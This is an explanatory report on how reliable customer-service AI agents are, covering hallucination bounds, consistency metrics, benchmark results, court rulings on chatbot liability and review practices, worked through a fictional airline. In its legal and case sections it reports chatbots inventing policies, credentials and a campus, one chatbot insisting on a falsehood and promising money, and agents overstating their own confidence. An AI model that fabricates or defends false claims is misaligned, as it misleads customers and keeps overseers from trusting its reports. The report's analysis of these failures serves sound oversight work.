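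Some true facts will be missing from the training data. Statisticians can estimate how much of future text will consist of such unseen facts from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model gives unseen statements at least roughly as much probability as they have in real text. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so it generates falsehoods at about that rate. In the simplest version, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

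$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, $n$. Suppose MF is 30%, $n$ is a million, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The last two terms are then 0.03% and 0.7%, so the model must generate falsehoods at least 29% of the time when it writes about facts of this kind.

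Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite the paper's title. Developers can reduce hallucination with further training, but this makes the model less well calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating models to favour facts they had learned well made them hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions gives no information once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

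For a closed-domain agent, the bound matters mainly when the document search fails and the model answers from memory. If the rule is in the prompt, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why the model must contradict it, because a program could compare each answer with the source and discard unsupported ones. Grounding checks attempt this but make mistakes, and the proof doesn't rule out more accurate checks.

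### How to measure repeated success

An airline can't learn from either proof how often its agent will fail, and testing each task once gives only part of the answer. Many customers will ask for the same thing, so the airline also needs to know whether an agent that handles a request correctly once will do so every time. The metric pass^k measures this as the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

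To estimate it, Yao and colleagues run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The lower term is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the upper term is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the successful runs. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs and $k$ is 5, there are 252 groups of five runs, and 126 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 0.5.

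The formula corrects for a bias in the simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which here gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With a small number of runs, the simpler method gives results that are too high on average.

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. That suits a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a customer who asks about a refund usually acts on the first answer.

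Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use another measure, outcome consistency:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of } (2s - 1)^2$$

Here $s$ is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

These measures can separate two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. A predictable agent always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest. An erratic agent has a one in ten chance of failing any task on any run. Their true scores would be:

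| | Average success | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable agent | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The airline can fix the predictable agent more easily. If that agent always fails on half-used tickets, the airline can clarify the rule for those tickets or send those customers to a human. The erratic agent doesn't fail on a predictable set of tasks, so the airline would have to check everything it does.

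The predictable agent doesn't fail fewer customers, though. It gives everyone with a half-used ticket the wrong answer, even if they ask again. An agent that failed every task would also have a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so consistency means little without the success rate.

Running each task only a few times also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because it would succeed in all five runs of many tasks by luck.

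### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used twelve measures, including outcome consistency, on the airline part of τ-bench and a 165-task part of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if it allowed that setting.

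Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The score averages an agent's consistency from run to run, its ability to cope with changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. It excludes rule violations because averaging them with other results could hide rare but serious ones.

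Most models already scored close to the maximum at coping with failed tools and changed data formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise, which may partly explain the slow improvement. It doesn't explain why outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of tools each time but use them in a different order.

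The researchers also reworded the requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, as real customers might. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, while several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does less damage than it would in an open-ended web search. If so, a narrow scope gives a business some protection against errors caused by wording.

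After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. On the airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, although newer Claude models were somewhat better. Most models' scores separated successes from failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline therefore can't count on an agent to recognize its own failures and hand those customers to a human.

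The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which code in the payment tool could often prevent. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken rules, so the exact counts are less certain than the trend.

The airline results come from only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. A benchmark with a wrong answer key can overstate an agent's error rate by counting correct behaviour as failure, and it can also understate the rate.

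Sierra, which created τ-bench, has since corrected many of the tasks and released a larger version, τ³-Bench, that also tests voice agents and agents that search company documents. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks on the first attempt. By March 2026, according to Sierra, leading models routinely completed more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecoms tasks.

The document test was much harder. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. If it succeeded once at a task, it had about a 36% chance of also succeeding in all of the next three attempts. Even with the right documents supplied, the best result was about 40%, so search was only part of the difficulty. Sierra notes that the best scores have changed since March.

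Voice also lowers success rates. *τ-Voice* found that GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% even with clear audio.

These failures include forgotten steps and wrong bookings as well as confabulation and prompt deviation, but they give a rough idea of how much is left for guardrails to do. An agent that completes 85% of its tasks fails about one in seven.

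### A design that gives stable answers

Giving the model less to decide can make a guardrail or reviewer more stable. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system from Fujitsu that checks confidentiality agreements against a company's policies. Before any review, a language model turns each written policy into a logical rule made of simple conditions. One rule depends on whether an agreement covers spoken information and whether the deadline for confirming it in writing is ten days or less.

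To review an agreement, the software finds the relevant clauses and gives a model true-or-false questions about them, such as whether the deadline is within ten days. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then applies the rule to the answers to determine whether the agreement complies.

Malik and colleagues tested this on five real agreements and 95 policies, which made 475 decisions, and ran everything ten times at temperature 0 with GPT-4.1. For comparison, they also asked the model directly whether each agreement complied:

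| Method | Right in a single run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Direct question with step-by-step reasoning | 75.5% | 66.6% |
| Direct question with a clarified rule added | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Clarifying the rules made the direct method more accurate, but it still lost about five percentage points over ten runs. PolicyGuard lost 1.3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to PolicyGuard's fixed code, which lets the model's answers vary only on narrow questions.

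PolicyGuard's remaining errors were mostly systematic. It made the same decision in all ten runs in 97.0% of cases, and the right decision in all ten runs in 92.1%, so it made the same wrong decision ten times in about 4.9% of cases. Its average error rate was 6.6%, which means about three quarters of its errors came from cases it got wrong every time. Making the system fully deterministic would remove at most the remaining quarter, and only if all the answers that now vary became correct.

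The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because most agreements complied with most policies, and a program that approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time. PolicyGuard was much better than that program at finding violations, but on the agreement where it did worst, fewer than half of the problems it flagged were real. All the policies came from one company, and the system reviews documents rather than talking to customers.

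An airline could still use the design. Hong and colleagues could enforce τ²-bench's compensation rule in code only by requiring the customer to use one exact word. A model could instead decide whether the customer has asked for compensation, and code could unlock the compensation tool only if the answer is yes. The model would sometimes answer wrongly, but a customer couldn't persuade it to ignore the rule, because the code would apply the rule.

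### How many test conversations are enough

Suppose the airline adds its guardrails, tests the whole system on 3,000 conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

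$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% | about 10,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

An agent that fails one customer in ten could therefore still get a perfect result on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. Even 3,000 conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, or 100 failures in 100,000 conversations. If one of the 3,000 fails, the highest plausible rate rises to about 0.16%.

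A test this strict is also hard to pass. In the earlier example, a guard that caught 90% of deviations left 100 in 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1%. An agent with that rate would average three failures in 3,000 conversations and have only a 5% chance of producing none. It would need a rate of about 3.5 in 100,000 or lower to have a 90% chance of passing.

To estimate the overall failure rate, the airline should use most of its runs on different conversations rather than repeats. Testing 300 different conversations ten times each also makes 3,000 runs, but if the agent is predictable, the nine repeats of each conversation add nothing to the estimate, and the test rules out only failure rates above 1%. Repeats are useful for telling a predictable agent from an erratic one.

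The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a model grades the conversations and detects only 70% of failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.14% even when the model finds none in 3,000 conversations. The airline can estimate how many failures the grader misses by having staff review a random sample of the conversations the grader passed.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of customers have a kind of conversation that the test set doesn't contain, for instance because a storm has closed an airport and the booking system keeps failing. If the agent fails in 20% of these conversations, it will fail 400 customers in every 100,000, even if it passed every test and handles everyone else perfectly.

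Test sets are especially likely to lack such conversations, because people can only write tests for situations they have thought of. The same people have usually also written the prompt and the guardrails with those situations in mind. Randomly sampling real conversations is better, but it can miss rare kinds too. If a kind occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none.

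Rabanser and colleagues explain why this problem is worse for AI agents than for many other engineered systems. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and limits on the operating conditions. AI agents usually meet none of these requirements. A closed-domain agent comes closer, because the airline knows which tools the agent has and can define a wrong refund exactly, but customers can still write anything to it.

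Before launch, the airline can draw its test conversations from past chats with human staff, although customers may write differently to a machine. After launch, staff can grade a random sample of live conversations, which will include unexpected ones about as often as they occur. At 300 a week, they would grade 3,000 in ten weeks. If the airline changes the model, the prompt or the documents during that time, it has to start counting again, because the earlier conversations were with a different version of the agent.

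## What the remaining errors mean for businesses

Suppose the fictional airline's agent, with its guardrails in place, still makes 100 wrong promises in a month of 100,000 conversations. Some customers will act on those promises and lose money. Courts in Canada, Germany and China have begun to decide when a company is liable for what its chatbot tells people, and they don't all agree.

### The Air Canada decision

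Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it accepted no such requests after travel.

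Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the reduced fare six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused, and it still didn't pay after one of its employees admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it.

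The claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points. The link to the correct rule didn't help Air Canada, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

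Another company might defend itself better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Because the test was reasonable care, a company with good records of how it tested its chatbot could at least argue that it had been careful.

The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot's error was an AI hallucination, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) and many other articles present it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but language models already existed, so the date doesn't rule one out. However, the airline told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which sounds more like correcting a prepared answer. If a person had written the answer, every customer who asked would have got the same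 wrong rule, and randomness would not have caused the error.

### Rulings on newer chatbots

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on an AI chatbot that Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, used on its website. The chatbot answered questions and scheduled appointments. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that it described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title that neither doctor held.

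A consumer association sued, and the court ordered Aesthetify to stop making such claims. The law firm Härting explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, so an answer that breaks competition law is a breach by the company. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and the Canadian one as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling wasn't final in June, and Aesthetify could still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

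Later that month, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates alongside the usual links. In January, searches for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" had produced two Overviews that tied the publisher to companies it had no connection with. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the page that both Overviews cited didn't mention the publisher.

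The court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements and banned most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a reader may take a self-contained answer at face value, and that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check its answers. They also thought Google could have compared the Overviews with their source pages, as a grounding check does. Google hadn't done so even after the publisher complained.

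By the time of the hearing, the search engine was generating a different text, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This didn't satisfy the court, which couldn't rule out a recurrence given the algorithms Google uses, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. Non-determinism matters here in a way it didn't for Air Canada. A company can delete a false sentence from a web page and promise that it won't come back, but it's much harder to promise that about a sentence a model might generate again. In Germany, each recurrence could lead to a fine.

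German law on AI summaries is still unsettled. Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges thought users would understand the text as a summary of other people's websites, not as the search engine's own commercial message. A Hamburg court was stricter and held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for the chatbot's publicly accessible false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

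The Berlin decision offers airlines little reassurance. A customer who asks an airline's agent about refunds expects the airline's own answer, not a summary of the web, so the Hamm ruling is the closer precedent.

The one clear win for a chatbot's developer comes from China. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot kept insisting the campus existed and eventually promised Liang 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer for just under 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal capacity, so its promise can't be a binding offer. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that Chinese courts base liability on the provider's fault, and that the judgment is final because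 neither side appealed.

That case was about a developer's chatbot giving information about a university the developer didn't run, so we can't infer from it how a Chinese court would treat an airline whose own agent promised a refund on its own tickets. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given out wrong information, so that claim didn't depend on a binding promise either.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, and mentions processing refunds as one use of agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that this responsibility is the same as for an employee's actions, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance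 isn't legally binding. In many other countries, nobody has tested whether businesses are responsible for what their agents do. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case, although they expect the courts there to reason much as the Canadian tribunal did.

### What kind of error each case was

Although it makes little difference in court whether a false answer was random, the business needs to know because random errors require different remedies from other errors. There is often too little public evidence to tell which kind occurred.

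In the Aesthetify case, the error probably didn't come from the source documents. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the website never described the managing directors as specialists. It did advertise that other doctors, some of whom had since left, held specialist titles. The chatbot may have transferred those titles to the directors. That would be a closed-domain error, and a grounding check might have caught it. It is unknown whether the chatbot would have given the same answer every time.

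The Google case looks more like a systematic error. The Overviews of January 20 and 26 had different wording and headings, but both linked the publisher to the wrong companies. A third, on February 10, was similar in its main points. A lower temperature wouldn't have fixed a mistake that persisted even as the wording changed. Three searches are a small sample, though.

Liang's conversation shows one invention leading to others, much as in the J.P. Morgan experiments. A fresh chat might have given a different answer.

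In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, a code editor, told a customer who kept getting logged out that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed. If he's right, the bot made up a policy to explain the fault it was asked about, rather than repeating an outdated one. A single email doesn't show whether the bot would have told other customers the same thing.

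Only repeated runs of the identical request could settle the matter, and those require records that most customers and journalists don't have.

### How agents compare with human staff

Human staff make wrong promises too, so an agent's error rate means little unless it is compared with that of the people it would replace. The Moffatt decision itself contains two human errors in arithmetic. It gives the total for two tickets costing $794.98 and $845.38 as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the sum of $380, $62.12 and $22.11 as $474.23 instead of $464.23. Both errors reduced Moffatt's damages, which by the tribunal's own method should have been $670.88, $20 more than it awarded.

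The airline can get a baseline, rather than an anecdote, by having staff grade a random sample of conversations handled by human employees. They should use the same checklist as for the AI agent, preferably without knowing whether a person or the agent handled each conversation.

The airline should compare the agent with human staff on the same kind of request, because the comparison is only fair if the conversations are equally hard. Suppose both give a wrong answer in 0.1% of easy conversations, but in hard ones the staff are wrong 2% of the time and the agent 4%. If the agent handles the easy conversations and hands over the hard ones, its error rate will be 0.1% and the staff's will be 2%. The agent will look twenty times better, even though it is only as accurate as the staff on easy conversations and would be wrong twice as often on hard ones.

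An employee who misremembers the refund rule misleads only the customers they talk to, whereas an agent with a systematic error misleads everyone who asks about the rule. But the airline can correct the agent for all customers at once, while it would have to retrain staff one by one.

Good evidence shows that language models can help with customer support, but the best of it is about models that assist human workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers as their employer introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, workers resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the best workers got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. A human still decided what to send, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model replies to customers on its own.

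Companies' own figures tend to measure how much they use agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 human-reviewed, agent-written code changes a week. These figures don't include what the agents got wrong or what the work would have cost without them.

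### What errors cost and what a review can find

The airline can roughly estimate the cost of its errors. If each of the 100 wrong promises costs $200 to put right, the airline loses $20,000 a month. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

It could pay staff to review conversations before the promises do any damage. Suppose that a review costs $1 and that reviewers spot every wrong promise. With a budget of $5,000, they can read 5% of the 100,000 conversations. They could choose that 5% at random, or they could read the 5% that concern refunds, where we'll assume 80% of the errors occur:

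| | Random 5% | Refund conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the review | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Wrong promises found | about 5 | 80 |
| Loss avoided | about $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Net result | about −$4,000 | +$11,000 |

In general, reviewing a type of conversation pays for itself if

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the share of those conversations that contain an error, $d$ is the share of errors the reviewer notices, $L$ is the loss from each error and $c$ is the cost of a review. For a random conversation the left side is 0.1% of $200, or 20 cents, which is well below the $1 cost. For a refund conversation it is 1.6% of $200, or $3.20. Even if reviewers noticed only half of the errors, reading the refund conversations would still be worthwhile.

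Random reviews are still useful for showing that a problem exists. If errors occur independently, a random 5% sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one wrong promise in a month. If that promise came from an outdated refund page, correcting the page prevents all later errors from the same source, which makes the discovery worth far more than $200.

Sampling the other conversations also tests the assumption that most errors occur in conversations about refunds. The airline will need patience, because if the other 95,000 conversations contain only 20 errors, a monthly sample of 500 would find about one error a year. If the airline finds three in the first month, the assumption is probably wrong.

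The $200 leaves out costs such as staff time spent on complaints, legal fees, fines, and the loss of customers who leave without complaining. The calculation also uses the same cost for every wrong promise. A rare $50,000 error would matter more than all 100 of these, and an average would hide it.

### Insurance

Insurance is a poor fit for routine errors. If an airline has 100 losses of $200 each, every one will usually be below the excess, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays. Insurance makes more sense for rare, expensive cases, such as a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of customers whom the agent misled in the same way.

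Whether an existing policy covers that case depends on its wording. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy forms, made optional exclusions for generative AI available to US insurers, who can add them to general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injury, property damage and things like defamation, so a wrong refund promise might fall outside them even without an exclusion. Policies for professional errors are a more natural place to look for coverage.

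Specialist cover also exists. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. To claim on such a policy, a business presumably needs test results from before the loss that show how well its agent originally performed. The airline should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an AI agent's false statements and unauthorized payments, as well as fines.

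### A reliability profile from finance

The claim "our agent is reliable" is too vague for insurers, regulators or customers to test. Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and five co-authors propose a standard way to make it specific enough. Their September 2026 working draft is written for financial services, but they think the approach could work elsewhere.

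A profile describes one deployed agent, including its model version, tools and permissions. It claims that the agent works reliably within

$$S(D) = (T,\ O,\ A^+,\ A^-,\ C)$$

where $D$ is the deployment, $T$ is how independently the agent acts, and $O$ is the setting it works in, including its customers and the cost of failure. $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the types of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. If the agent leaves any of these limits, the claim no longer holds.

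Hsu and colleagues want businesses to test the claim with repeated runs that include ordinary requests, requests outside the agent's scope, failed tools, conflicting instructions and attempts to provoke a forbidden action. They want businesses to set minimum acceptable results, called floors, before running the tests, and to report each result separately instead of combining them into one score.

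An airline's results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the right refund rule in all five runs | at least 95% | 97% |
| Forbidden refunds paid | 0 | 0 |
| Handovers when the documents contain no rule | at least 95% | 71% |
| Handovers when the agent could have answered | at most 10% | 6% |

This agent fails because, when no rule covers a question, it answers anyway 29% of the time, and those are the conversations in which it is most likely to invent something. The other three results are good, so an overall score could easily have obscured this failure. Because the airline set the minimum score in advance, it can't lower it to 70% after seeing the 71% result.

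A profile also expires. In the draft's two examples, it lasts for one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. A new model version, for example, can change the agent's answers.

Businesses can offer three levels of evidence about an agent. At level 1, they only compile their own documents and settings, without running the agent. At level 2, they test the agent themselves, and at level 3, an independent assessor tests it. A customer who hears that an agent "has a profile" should therefore ask which level of evidence supports it.

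The draft has no results yet. Hsu and colleagues haven't shown that a good profile predicts fewer incidents, and they list how many repetitions an agent needs as an open question. They don't propose general values for the floors, so a business could choose ones that are easy to meet. Still, a weak floor that everyone can read is better than an unstated one, and a regulator would learn more from the four rows in the airline's table than from a claim of 97% accuracy.

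### Which tasks to hand over

The profile's scale of independence is also a practical way to divide up the airline's work. It runs from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. The airline could use different levels for different tasks:

| Task | Level | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a seat | T4 | Hears afterwards if something went wrong |
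| A refund that one rule clearly covers | T3 | Takes over if the rule or the booking record is missing |
| A refund for a half-used ticket | T2 | Approves or rejects the agent's proposal |
| Compensation for a ruined trip | T0 | Decides, with the agent's summary of the case |

The agent suits tasks where a single record or rule determines the answer and the airline can check or undo the result. It should hand over when the documents have a gap, when a tool has failed, or when a customer disputes something the agent said earlier, because the model may keep defending it.

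Answering questions deserves more caution than it usually gets. Hsu and colleagues rank a message to a customer as harder to reverse than most changes to internal records. Moffatt's case supports this ranking. The airline had to pay for its chatbot's answer, even though the chatbot hadn't paid out any money or changed a booking. For answers about money, the airline can send text that staff have approved.

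Handing over to a human doesn't help much if they just click "approve". Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers accept everything within seconds, the agent is in effect working at T3, regardless of its settings. The airline can test whether reviewers are checking proposals by occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong one, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and blocking it before any money moves. For handovers in live conversations, it can measure how quickly a person replies and whether they received enough information to continue.

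### What records to keep

In Moffatt's case the customer had the screenshot, and the airline had nothing to tell the tribunal about its own chatbot. A business should be able to do better than that. For each conversation, the airline needs to keep:

- the full text, including tool calls and their results
- the passages that the document search returned, with their dates
- the versions of the model, system prompt and guardrails, and the settings
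- every guardrail verdict, and any confirmation the customer gave
- the name of anyone who approved an action or took over

With these, staff can investigate a complaint in an afternoon. They first compare the disputed answer with the saved passages. If the passages contain the false rule, the error came from the documents, which should be corrected. If they don't, staff rerun the saved request, say, twenty times to see whether the error is systematic or a confabulation. Failing to reproduce the false answer doesn't prove that the agent never gave it, since the error may be rare or the provider may have changed the model. The saved conversation still shows what the customer read.

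The airline should also log when each complaint arrived, what staff checked and what they changed. The Munich judges faulted Google for not comparing the Overviews with their sources after the publisher complained. They didn't decide whether a company has to check such statements before anyone complains, but they expected a real check after a complaint, and not only for obvious violations.

These records contain personal data, so the airline can't keep everything forever. It has to set a retention period that lasts at least as long as customers can make claims, restrict who can read the conversations, and remove names from the ones it reuses as tests.
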